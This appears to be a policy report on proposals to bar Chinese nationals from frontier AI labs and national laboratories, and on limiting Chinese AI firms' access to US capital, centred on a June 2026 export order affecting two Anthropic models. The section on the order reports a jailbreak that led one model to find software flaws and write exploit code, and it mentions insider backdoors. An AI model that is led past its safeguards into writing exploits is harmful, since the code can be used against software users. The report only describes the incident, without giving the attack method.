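# Barring Chinese nationals from frontier AI labs and cutting Chinese AI firms off from capital markets: the proposals, the arguments and the law

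## What has been proposed, and whom it would affect

American officials have spent several years looking for ways to keep the United States from equipping China as the two countries compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence. One group of proposals would keep Chinese nationals (citizens of the People's Republic of China) away from sensitive work at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some versions would exclude all foreigners. The other group would limit the investment, lending, listing and share trading that link Chinese AI firms to American markets.

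The two proposals are at different stages. As of early December 2026, no American law bars Chinese nationals from jobs at private frontier labs because of their nationality, although export rules restrict what some of them may see there. The US government has limited some American investment in Chinese technology since 2023.

Advocates link the two proposals because they see both know-how and capital as things the United States supplies to a rival. When the Treasury proposed new investment limits in October 2026, Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, said: "capital can accelerate military-relevant capabilities just as surely as technology transfer can," according to KSAT's *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026). On this view, a researcher who takes a training method to Beijing does much the same thing as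 a fund that pays a Beijing start-up's wages. The comparison is incomplete because a fund can stop paying, but nobody can take back a leaked secret. Investment also reaches Chinese firms by design, whereas most employees will never leak anything.

### What a frontier lab holds

The most obvious target for theft is a trained AI model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. The weights are stored in files, so a thief needs access to the machines that hold them, and a lab can limit that access to a small group.

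Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods that make training cheaper or models better, are harder to protect because a researcher can memorize them and leave. William Hannas, an analyst of Chinese technology, told GZERO Media that algorithms are China's other big deficit besides chips, one that leading Chinese scientists acknowledge.

Someone can also steal a lab's plans without access to its model weights. In October 2026 federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI. Prosecutors accuse him of plugging an audio recorder into the back of a television in an executive conference room. According to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, executives used the room to discuss technical progress, strategy and commercial relationships, and met government officials there around the time the recorder was in place.

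An insider can also do damage without taking anything. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, warned the Pentagon in October 2026 that a malicious employee could reveal how the military uses a model, or plant a backdoor in software that American forces rely on, according to IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*.

Hiring rules would not stop developers from copying a lab's work through distillation, which means training a smaller model on the answers of a larger one. A developer can collect those answers as an ordinary customer. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood described a memo in which OpenAI accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of doing this deliberately and in breach of its terms.

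### Proposals about people, from weakest to strongest

The labs already do some screening of their staff, and the government proposals would build on it. Anthropic says it runs strict vetting and insider-risk monitoring, and Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees cannot enter, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026).

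The mildest proposal would only make companies report what they do. In September 2026, Banks and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced a bill that would cover companies whose Pentagon AI contracts total at least $100 million. Such a company would have to disclose who can access its model weights, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). It would also have to describe how it vets personnel, according to *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (The Vanguard USA, 2026), which adds that coverage depends partly on how much the company or its model supplier spends on research. Neither account mentions a nationality test, but Banks tied the bill to Chinese nationals in American AI labs when he spoke to Fox.

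Individual vetting goes a step further, because people can be denied access. A lab, perhaps with government help, decides each person's access based on their contacts, conduct and finances. Khawam and Schnabel's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, published in Just Security in July 2026, sets out one version. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and government watch lists. Staff who query unreleased models would face questions about travel and foreign ties, and the few who can move raw weights would get the closest scrutiny.

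A lab could also exclude people from certain roles. Khawam and Schnabel accept this in one narrow case. American arms-export rules include a policy of refusing licences for Chinese nationals, and a model under test may produce weapons information covered by those rules. So a lab may have to keep Chinese nationals out of, for example, some tests that try to draw chemical or biological weapons knowledge from a model, though they could still use the model for other work.

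Losing access to unreleased models would be far more disruptive, since research at a frontier lab consists largely of working with them. Before June 2026, Trump administration officials raised the idea of barring foreign employees from such models, but dropped it from an executive order after the industry objected, according to a report in The Information cited by Just Security. A Commerce Department order of 12 June 2026 then had a similar effect for about two weeks, shutting foreign staff out of two Anthropic models. Both the idea and the order covered foreigners of every nationality.

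The clearest proposals for outright bans concern the Department of Energy's national laboratories, which are government research centres, not private companies. In 2024 the Senate Intelligence Committee voted to bar citizens of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba who lacked permanent residence in the United States, with waivers available (Ambrose 2024, *US Lawmakers Aim to Limit Citizens of China and Russia*). The House preferred a narrower ban, which would have kept Chinese and Russian citizens out of the non-public areas of the department's security laboratories. At a Senate hearing in February 2025, Paul Dabbar, a former Energy Department under secretary, proposed a default ban on Chinese nationals alone, with the department free to grant exceptions, as Han reported for the South China Morning Post.

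The strictest proposal is a total ban. In January 2026 Senators Tom Cotton, James Lankford and other Republicans asked the Energy Department to deny Chinese nationals access to "any national laboratory site, information, or technology". Their letter, reproduced in the Office of Senator James Lankford's *Lankford, Cotton, and Colleagues Urge Department of Energy to Ban Chinese Nationals*, does not provide for waivers.

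Private individuals have proposed similar limits for companies. Jacob Coxon, who did research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, wants mandatory background checks and possibly hiring limits like those in aerospace, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. Palmer Luckey, who runs the arms maker Anduril, and the venture investor Shaun Maguire urged the industry to concentrate on hiring American citizens, according to Infobae's *El arresto de un ingeniero de OpenAI reavivó temores* (2026). Unlike any of the bans above, their proposal also leaves out permanent residents.

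### Nationality, status and descent

Public debate about these rules often confuses nationality, immigration status and ethnicity, which the law treats separately. Nationality (here the same as citizenship) is a person's legal membership of a state. Immigration status is the permission under which a non-citizen lives in the United States. Ethnicity is based on descent and creates no legal tie to any government.

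A hypothetical research team at a frontier lab has four members. Wei is a Chinese citizen on a work visa. Lian is a Chinese citizen with a green card, which makes her a lawful permanent resident. Jun grew up in Chengdu and is now a naturalised American citizen. Under Chinese law, he lost his Chinese nationality when he settled abroad and took another. Grace was born in Ohio to parents of Chinese descent and has only ever been an American citizen.

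US export law treats Wei as a foreign person but not Lian, although she is also a Chinese national. It defines a foreign person as anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected refugee or asylee. The drafters disagree about how to treat Lian. The table shows how each kind of rule would affect the team if Congress or the labs extended the national-laboratory texts to private companies.

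| Rule | Wei (work visa) | Lian (green card) | Jun (naturalised) | Grace (born American) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting of all staff by role | Access after checks | Access after checks | Access after checks | Access after checks |
| No weapons-related tests for Chinese nationals, under arms-export rules | Other work only | Full access | Full access | Full access |
| No unreleased models for foreign persons | No access to them | Full access | Full access | Full access |
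| Ban with waivers, on the Senate committee's 2024 terms | Out, unless waived | Full access | Full access | Full access |
| Total ban on Chinese nationals, on the wording of the 2026 letter | Out | Out | Full access | Full access |
| American citizens only | Out | Out | Full access | Full access |

None of the nationality rules in the table would apply to Jun or Grace. Only vetting, the mildest proposal, would affect them. A reviewer who asks about regular travel to China or continuing contact with people there will have more questions for Jun, whose parents may still live in Chengdu, than for a colleague with no family abroad.

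The team has no foreigners from any other country. A Canadian engineer on a work visa would keep her job under a rule about Chinese nationals but lose her access under a rule about foreign persons. In the OpenAI case, Alfozan is a Saudi citizen with a green card, so of the rules in the table, only vetting or a citizens-only policy would have applied to him.

Official statements also blur these categories. The senators wrote in their January 2026 letter that about 3,200 Chinese nationals were approved for access to the national laboratories in fiscal year 2024, and noted that this figure leaves out permanent residents. In March 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told a court that Anthropic's reliance on staff with ties to China was one of the department's concerns, according to Infobae. "Ties" could describe any of the four people in the imagined team. The FBI has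 tried to limit its concern to the Chinese government's conduct. MeriTalk, reporting on the senators' letter, noted the bureau's statement that its adversary is neither the Chinese people nor people of Chinese descent.

A worker's status can also change. In April 2026, Katrina Mulligan, of OpenAI's national security team, called for a fast track to citizenship for foreign AI workers. Such a law would move Wei to Jun's column, where none of the table's nationality rules apply.

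### Three flows of money

Capital is mainly equity or debt. Equity is a share of ownership that gives the buyer a claim on future profits but no promise of repayment. Debt is a loan that the borrower must repay with interest, and it gives the lender no ownership.

Either form can move in three directions. The first is from the United States into Chinese AI firms, as when a California venture fund buys a stake in a Hangzhou start-up. The outbound investment rules forbid certain deals of this kind and require notice of others. The version the Treasury proposed in October 2026 would exclude many financial investments, including stock purchases.

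Chinese firms can also raise money in American markets by selling new shares or bonds to the public. Alibaba, which develops the Qwen AI models, did so when it listed in New York in 2014. In these sales the firm seeks out the investors, and thousands of them may each hold a tiny stake. When investors later trade the shares among themselves, the company receives no new money, though a high share price makes its next sale of stock easier. A ban on new listings would therefore affect what the firm can spend quite differently from a ban on Americans holding its existing shares.

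The remaining flow of capital is from Chinese investors into American labs. Stopping it would deprive American labs of money, not their Chinese rivals, so the case for a ban rests on what a shareholder may learn or demand. Saudi and Emirati investments in American AI, for example, often come with obligations to build advanced technology in the Gulf, according to Infobae.

Some proposals span all three. In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies that steal intellectual property through distillation, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The strictest sanctions bar Americans from almost all dealings with a firm, including investment. By November officials had not sanctioned any company over distillation. They were instead discussing whether to make American companies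 disclose their use of Chinese models. A disclosure rule would concern customers' choices and would not restrict investment in either direction.

### Chronology, 2018 to December 2026

- April 2018: The first Trump administration considers barring Chinese students and scientists from sensitive university research, as Kwon reported in *Trump Administration Considers Restrictions on Chinese Researchers*.
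- 2023: President Biden signs an order restricting American investment in Chinese semiconductors, quantum computing and AI.
- March 2024: Prosecutors charge a Google engineer, a Chinese national, with stealing the company's AI trade secrets.
- June 2024: The Senate Intelligence Committee backs a ban, with waivers, on citizens of five countries at the national laboratories.
- February 2025: Dabbar proposes a default ban on Chinese nationals there.
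- December 2025: Congress writes the outbound investment programme into law and widens it.
- January 2026: A court convicts the former Google engineer of economic espionage.
- January 2026: Cotton, Lankford and colleagues ask for a total ban at the national laboratories.
- March 2026: The Pentagon cites Anthropic's China-linked staff in court papers.
- 12 June 2026: The Commerce Department requires a licence before any foreign person may use Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models.
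- 26 June 2026: The department exempts Anthropic's own foreign staff for Mythos 5, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*.
- 30 June 2026: The department lifts the controls on both models.
- July 2026: Bessent raises the threat of sanctions on Chinese AI firms.
- 13 August 2026: A member of the House introduces a bill to stop national laboratories admitting certain foreign nationals, the subject of AIP's *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2026* (2026).
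- 29 September 2026: Banks and Gillibrand introduce their reporting bill.
- 9 October 2026: Federal agents arrest Alfozan.
- 22 October 2026: The Treasury proposes its rule to carry out the 2025 investment law.
- November 2026: The Commerce Department restricts remote access to advanced AI chips, a week after Nvidia's chief executive resigned over an affair with a suspected Chinese spy, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.
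- November 2026: Reuters reports the plan to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese AI models.

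## The June 2026 order that shut foreign staff out of two models

The Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026 is the only known case in which the US government has barred a frontier lab's foreign employees from the lab's own models. It covered two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and lasted two and a half weeks. None of the reported reasons concerned the conduct of Anthropic's staff. Its foreign employees lost access because the department used a legal tool that distinguishes people by citizenship and residence.

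### The staff ban that officials dropped

Just Security, citing The Information, reported that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees from frontier models. They dropped the idea after the industry objected, and it is unclear how far they had got with it. Politico published a leaked draft of the June executive order on 22 May, and the text President Trump signed on 2 June was nearly identical, according to Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, lists two notable changes. Officials cut the government's early access to new models from 90 days to 30, and they added the Commerce Secretary to the list of people to consult. Neither change concerns staff, so a clause on foreign employees, if one was ever written, had probably been removed before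 the draft leaked.

The signed order, The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has no provision on who may work at a lab. It asks agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their strongest models up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The term "insider-risk" appears once, in a list of protections that should accompany the government's access. The order's disclaimer of any mandatory licence for new models applies only to the section on that framework. The order left the Commerce Department's separate powers over exports unchanged, and the department used them ten days later.

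### The letter to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, while Mythos 5, which has fewer, went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that their prompts led the model to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

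The two sides disagree about what happened next. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Anthropic said that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that other public models could find the same flaws. A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that officials were also motivated by a suspicion that a China-linked group had already got into Mythos 5, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026).

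The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to get a licence before releasing either model to any destination worldwide or to "any 'foreign person' wherever located". He threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. People close to the company told Fortune (2026) and The Irish Times (*Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, 2026) that it had 90 minutes to comply.

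Lawyers call this device an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department can restrict a technology by publishing a rule, usually after inviting public comment. With an "is informed" letter, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, instead privately tells one company that a certain kind of transaction now needs a licence, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. The requirement takes effect at once. The bureau had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, says June was the first time the government enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

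An export rule can apply to an engineer in San Francisco because US law treats giving a foreign person controlled technology, even in an American office, as exporting it to their home country. These are called deemed exports, and Lutnick's letter expressly included them. It is disputed whether using a model counts as a "release" and whether the department had authority for the order as a whole.

Most news coverage described the order as a ban on "foreign nationals", and some described it as a ban on non-citizens. The letter was narrower because it used the export-law term "foreign person", which doesn't cover green-card holders. On the imagined team, Wei would have lost access to both models, but Lian, who has a green card, could lawfully have kept it.

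### Why Anthropic switched the models off for everyone

To comply with the order and keep serving its customers, Anthropic would have had to know the citizenship and immigration status of every user. The company wrote on 30 June that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". An internet address gives only a rough location, which is a poor guide to citizenship because a Canadian student in Ohio counts as a foreign person while an American tourist in Toronto does not. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and the order applied immediately, so the company disabled both models worldwide that evening, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

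Anthropic did have a way to tell which of its employees the order covered, because American employers must check that each worker may legally work in the country. It cut off those employees because Lutnick's order made no exception for them. The company's two public statements do not mention whether its American staff kept using the models internally.

Rozenshtein thought this part of the order might defeat its own purpose. He argued that a control on the models' weights, which he considered the best legal fit, would cover Anthropic's foreign staff, including some of the researchers needed to fix the weakness that worried the government. It would not cover ordinary customers, because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers.

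### The reaction

On Sunday 14 June more than 100 cybersecurity specialists, from companies including Adobe and Nvidia, asked the government to lift the controls. In a letter covered in ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026), they wrote that Mythos was good at finding and exploiting software flaws but not uniquely good, and that many of them used other models for the same work. They thought it dangerous to take the best tools from people defending against hackers without a good reason while Chinese models were only months behind. Their argument was for customers' access, and it would apply only weakly to a rule that just restricted whom labs could employ.

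Other labs were more worried about a crackdown on foreign AI talent, which The Information covered under the headline *Anthropic Ban Stirs Concerns at OpenAI and Beyond*. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told employees in a weekend message that the company had argued forcefully to the government that staying ahead in AI depends on hiring the best people from anywhere, according to The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026), which relayed The Information's account. Kwon added that OpenAI was still trying to work out what the action meant for the rest of the field.

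Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* argued that if the directive became general policy, developing frontier models might become unprofitable and potentially even illegal, given how many foreigners work on them at every major lab. The government never issued a permanent rule for the whole industry. Nearly a week after the order, many Anthropic workers still had little idea why the restrictions existed, according to NDTV, citing The New York Times.

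Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, celebrated the order. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities, which added to the suspicion that the order was a punishment. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order struck down.

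### How the controls ended

Anthropic flew a senior technical team to Washington over the first weekend. Its staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and talks continued almost daily after that. According to The State of AI, an administration official told Axios that the restrictions would stay until the government's own security systems were stronger, possibly within a few weeks.

Lutnick first eased the order on 26 June, in a second letter that dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for "Anthropic's foreign national employees", as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list covered more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick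 reserved the right to change the terms if circumstances changed.

The second letter did not mention Fable 5, so for the next four days Anthropic's foreign staff could use the version with fewer safeguards, while the version built for the public still required a licence. The negotiators were dealing with the two products separately, and the staff rules depended on the product, so it is hard to read the difference as a judgment about how far the government trusted the employees.

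On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. In his letter, Lutnick linked the decision to security commitments, according to DW. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said the classifier blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The company also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, faster warnings about jailbreaks, joint research, and work on a common security standard for the industry. None of these published promises covers hiring, vetting or the nationality of staff.

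Anthropic's account gives no figure for lost revenue, lost research time or resignations. For 14 days its foreign employees needed a licence for Mythos 5, and for 18 days they needed one for Fable 5. The public had no access to Fable 5 for 19 days. Some of the disruption continued after the order ended, because the new classifier blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often than the old one did.

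### What has followed for staff

The White House stayed involved in model releases, but moved towards choosing which customers got access. In late June two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the rollout of its GPT-5.6 model, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement. By mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both labs, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026). The request to OpenAI concerned outside partners, and no report of it mentions a limit on OpenAI's own foreign employees.

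The voluntary testing framework that Trump ordered in June may affect staff more directly. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), relaying Axios, reported that the government reviews new models in secure environments and that AI company employees face limits on using them for 30 days during the review. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that officials had finished the framework by the beginning of August but had not published it. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

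The restriction would be considerable if it covered a lab's internal research, since it would shut out American citizens as well as foreigners. It may only bar company staff from using the copy under government review. The Blaze's account does not make clear which is the case, and it mentions no nationality test. OpenAI put its Astra model through the process in September, and Altman called the experience "productive", which suggests that the company's researchers could still use the model that month.

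As of early December 2026, the Commerce Department has published no rule on foreign employees' access to frontier models, and no other lab is known to have received a letter like Anthropic's. But the government has not renounced the method. The June settlement covered two models by name, and Khawam and Schnabel warned in Just Security in July that the threat of similar action against future models from any lab remained. The administration's policy was also inconsistent, since a presidential memorandum had offered labs help with vetting personnel days before the Anthropic letter.

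### Would a bar on Chinese nationals alone work the same way?

A rule that covered only Chinese nationals on a lab's payroll would be much easier to obey than the June order. The worldwide shutdown happened because Anthropic could not identify its customers, and a staff rule would not require it to, so the public's loss of Fable 5 is a poor guide to the effects of the narrower rule. If the rule also covered Chinese customers, the same problem would return, because a lab would have to find the Chinese citizens among hundreds of millions of users.

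The narrower rule would also remove fewer people, though no lab publishes how many Chinese nationals it employs. The harm would depend on who was removed and whether they or their colleagues left. Two and a half weeks was too short to show whether people would leave, particularly as staff had reason to expect the order to end.

The June episode provides almost no evidence on theft. The order responded to a jailbreak, which a customer can use without help from anyone at the company. The reported worries about China concerned an outside group suspected of having access to Mythos 5 and, according to Semafor, a partner that officials thought was too closely linked to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications provider. Removing Chinese employees from Anthropic would not have closed either route.

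The episode shows that the government can shut a class of employees out of a model in an evening, with one letter and no public process. But a letter based on the export rules would let Lian keep her access, so anyone who wants to exclude every Chinese citizen, as the senators do at the national laboratories, would need a different legal tool.

On 26 June, after two weeks of talks, Lutnick could also have tried the narrower rule by readmitting Anthropic's Canadian and British employees but not its Chinese ones, since export law already treats countries differently. Instead, the wording that Axios and Semafor quoted readmitted all of the company's foreign employees. Anthropic may have given private assurances about particular people, but neither side has disclosed any.

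## The case for barring Chinese nationals

Advocates of a nationality bar do not need to believe that most Chinese researchers are spies. They argue that the Chinese government can put pressure on any of its citizens in ways an American employer cannot detect, so a loyal employee today may become a leak next year. Nobody appears to have published the full argument as a case for a ban at private companies. Its parts come from senators writing about government laboratories, from former security officials, and from analysts who think the danger is real but do not ask for a ban. Put together, it has five steps:

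1. Frontier labs hold secrets of military value.
2. A researcher can pass on some of them in a conversation that leaves no record.
3. The Chinese government can make its citizens hand over what they know, using their relatives, their property and the law.
4. Vetting cannot see that pressure, which may begin long after the check.
5. Excluding Chinese citizens is therefore the only reliable filter.

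Many people who study security at the labs accept that the labs' secrets are valuable and that Chinese officials coerce people abroad. They disagree mostly about whether vetting is enough to manage the risk.

### Secrets that fit into a short conversation

The claim about military value is the least disputed. Mahmood (2026) warned in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* that hackers who stole an American model's weights could cheaply adapt the model for warfare, surveillance or cyberattacks.

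Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought the labs' weak security to wide attention in June 2024 with *Situational Awareness*, an essay predicting that AI far beyond human ability might arrive before the end of the decade. The brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, then spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals and former special-forces operators. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) gave the most detailed public account of the risk from lab staff.

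Current and former lab researchers told the authors that a single algorithmic insight could let a rival train a model ten times more efficiently, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. In the authors' hypothetical case, a thief spends $1 billion to build a model that would otherwise cost $10 billion, hardware included. Their real example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose designers used three fairly simple techniques that, the authors say, made training more than ten times as efficient.

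The DeepSeek example is good evidence that simple ideas can be worth billions. But DeepSeek published those techniques itself, so the example is also evidence that Chinese developers can find such ideas without stealing them.

If an important idea can be passed on in ten minutes, as claimed, many of a lab's usual defences would not protect it. Locking up model weights and logging every file transfer does not stop an employee from explaining the idea over dinner. The lab can only control who learns the idea in the first place, which is why advocates concentrate on hiring and access.

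### How officials apply pressure

Intelligence professionals told Harris and Harris that the pressure escalates. Officials start with small measures, such as limiting a relative's health care or career. If that fails, they may seize property, imprison relatives or make them disappear, and agents may physically intimidate the person in the United States.

Most of the chapter's important claims about people rest on interviewees whom the authors do not name:

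| Claim by Harris and Harris | Who told them |
|---|---|
| One insight can make training ten times more efficient, and an expert can explain it in ten minutes | Current and former lab researchers |
| Well over half of frontier researchers were born abroad, and a "pretty high portion" are Chinese nationals | One senior researcher at a leading lab |
| Chinese intelligence selects people by descent, not only by citizenship | Several former defence and intelligence officers |
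| Chinese students at Berkeley panicked during a power cut because they had to check in at set times or their families would suffer | One former senior national security executive, retelling a dormitory assistant's account |
| Chinese agents have obtained unpublished Google research | One former senior intelligence official |
| The Chinese government has "severely penetrated" all the frontier labs | One former defence official |

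Outsiders cannot check these claims, although anonymity is normal in this field and former officials may know of cases they cannot publish. The Berkeley story had passed through several people before it reached the authors. The authors also write in their summary, without qualification, that a large fraction of frontier researchers are Chinese nationals, but the personnel chapter supports this only with one researcher's impression.

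Mahmood writes that about 38% of the top AI researchers at American labs and research institutions earned their first degree in China, and he believes the vast majority of them are Chinese nationals. The figure comes from a 2022 count by MacroPolo, a think tank, that covered universities as well as companies. The count is based on where people studied, so readers can't tell from it how many have since become permanent residents or American citizens.

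Harris and Harris believe that Chinese officials also pressure people of Chinese descent who are not Chinese citizens, including some Americans with family or money on the mainland. They acknowledge in a footnote that public sources tend to emphasise nationality. If their interviewees are right, officials could also pressure Jun, the naturalised American on the imagined team, and a rule based on citizenship would not cover him.

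### What the National Intelligence Law requires

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, which took effect in June 2017, requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep secret whatever they learn of it. Under Article 14, intelligence agencies may ask citizens for that help. Advocates of a ban rely on the law because it seems to tie the risk to citizenship. Paul Dabbar, the former Energy Department official who proposed the default ban, made the same point about the National Security Law, a separate 2015 statute.

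American officials usually read Article 7 as imposing an unconditional duty. Senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee wrote in June 2026 that it obliges every Chinese citizen to cooperate on demand, wherever they live. Mahmood told Congress that the article leaves Chinese researchers little choice but to comply.

Some specialists in Chinese law read the National Intelligence Law more narrowly. They point out that the duty to assist covers only lawful intelligence work, and that Article 8 requires the agencies to respect human rights and people's lawful interests. The law sets penalties for obstructing intelligence officers but none specifically for declining to help them. It is also unclear whether the duty applies to citizens abroad. Chinese officials have denied that the law forces companies to spy overseas.

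The narrower reading would not help a researcher much. China has no independent courts to protect someone who refused, and officers who threaten a family do not need a statute to do it. The law is therefore weak evidence about how often coercion happens. The stronger part of the argument is officials' power over relatives in China, which doesn't depend on the researcher's passport.

Advocates have not settled which of the two dangers they want to address. If the legal duty is the problem, a ban should cover Lian, who has a green card but remains a Chinese citizen. If relatives are the problem, it should cover Lian and probably Jun. The bills so far exempt both of them.

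### Why advocates distrust vetting

The eleven Republican senators who wrote to the Energy Department in January 2026 gave two reasons why they thought vetting was insufficient. One, MeriTalk reported, was that Chinese scientists were arriving faster than the department could vet them. A larger vetting staff could fix that problem.

The senators' other reason, which is harder to answer, is that vetting may not reveal links to the Communist Party, a party of about 98 million members. They warned that even people with no such links "can be compelled in one way or another" to disclose what they learned, according to The Washington Times (2026).

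Suppose a lab checks Wei, the Chinese citizen on a work visa, before hiring him. His finances are in order, he does not belong to the party, and he has no contact with Chinese officials. Two years later an officer visits his mother. No check when he was hired could have predicted the visit, and Wei now has a strong reason to hide it. Monitoring him at work may not help either if he passes on what he knows only in conversation.

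Anna Puglisi, formerly the US government's national counterintelligence officer for East Asia, agreed at a Senate hearing in February 2025 that Chinese nationals at the national laboratories could come under immense pressure. But she did not conclude that America should exclude them. She said closing the country's doors would help China as much as ignoring the problem would, and proposed a fast lane for researchers who accept clear security rules. Her testimony is in the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Research Security Risks Posed by Foreign Nationals from Countries of Risk* (2025).

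Harris and Harris do not ask for a ban either. They write that Chinese researchers have been invaluable to American technology, and that the United States will have to "vet, clear, and hire top talent from other countries". They suggest, for example, wider use of the Limited Access Authorization, which lets a foreigner with rare skills see specified classified material without a full security clearance. National laboratories already use it to hire people from abroad.

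They also want a better clearance process than the government's, which they call slow and poor at using available information. Theirs would search foreign-language sources, the dark web and advertising data. An executive order would let labs hire and dismiss people based on the results without facing wrongful-termination lawsuits. Staff would have to answer detailed questions about where their relatives live and might have to hand over personal phones and laptops for review.

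Harris and Harris expect these measures to slow research, and they accept that some of the most capable people may fail the checks. They designed the measures for a government-backed project to build superintelligence, not for the labs as ordinary companies. Although they describe Chinese coercion in more detail than the other writers do, they believe that intrusive vetting could manage it well enough to keep hiring foreigners.

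### The national laboratories as a model

Supporters of a ban point to the restrictions Congress has already placed on three of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories, the nuclear weapons laboratories Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Ambrose (2024) described the terms just before the final vote in *Congress Poised to Restrict NNSA Labs from Admitting Citizens of Four Countries*. From 15 April 2025, the laboratories had to keep citizens and agents of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea out of their non-public areas, unless the Energy Secretary waived the rule for a particular person.

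The rule exempts American citizens and permanent residents, so it would not exclude Lian. It also exempts people involved in certain efforts against terrorism or the spread of weapons. The Biden White House had objected that an earlier version would limit contact with Chinese and Russian weapons experts, and this exemption partly addresses that concern. Some buildings are used for both weapons work and basic research, such as the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser at Livermore. Officials may divide them so that the rule covers only the weapons side.

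Congress had imposed a similar restriction in November 1999, when it barred citizens of "sensitive" countries, including China, Russia and Iran, from visiting the same three laboratories. That ban ended on 12 October 2000, according to the Arms Control Association's *Foreign Visits to U.S. Nuclear Labs to Resume* (2000).

Dabbar wants to extend the current restriction to all 17 laboratories. He told the Senate hearing that during the first Trump administration, requests to work with Chinese citizens had to come to him. He believed that officials had since delegated many of these decisions to the laboratories, where a Chinese employee could recommend visitors from China. He presented his default ban as a way to reverse this. He wanted the department's under secretaries to approve all exceptions personally and list them for Congress.

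Cotton also complained that a scientist rejected by one laboratory could apply to another, and that China does not admit Americans to comparable sites.

In March 2025 Cotton and five Republican colleagues introduced the *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2025*, or GATE Act, in the US Senate. The bill would do much of what Dabbar wanted. It would bar citizens of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba from the premises, information and technology of every national laboratory, and cancel approvals already granted. Permanent residents would be exempt.

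The Energy Secretary could waive the ban for one person at a time after consulting the department's intelligence chief and a senior FBI official. The Secretary would have to certify that the benefits to the United States of admitting the person outweighed the security and economic risks. The laboratory would need the waiver in writing. Within 30 days, the Secretary would have to give six congressional committees the person's country, the dates of the request and the decision, and the specific reasons. The Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026) described the House version as requiring FBI clearance, but the Senate text requires the Secretary only to consult the FBI.

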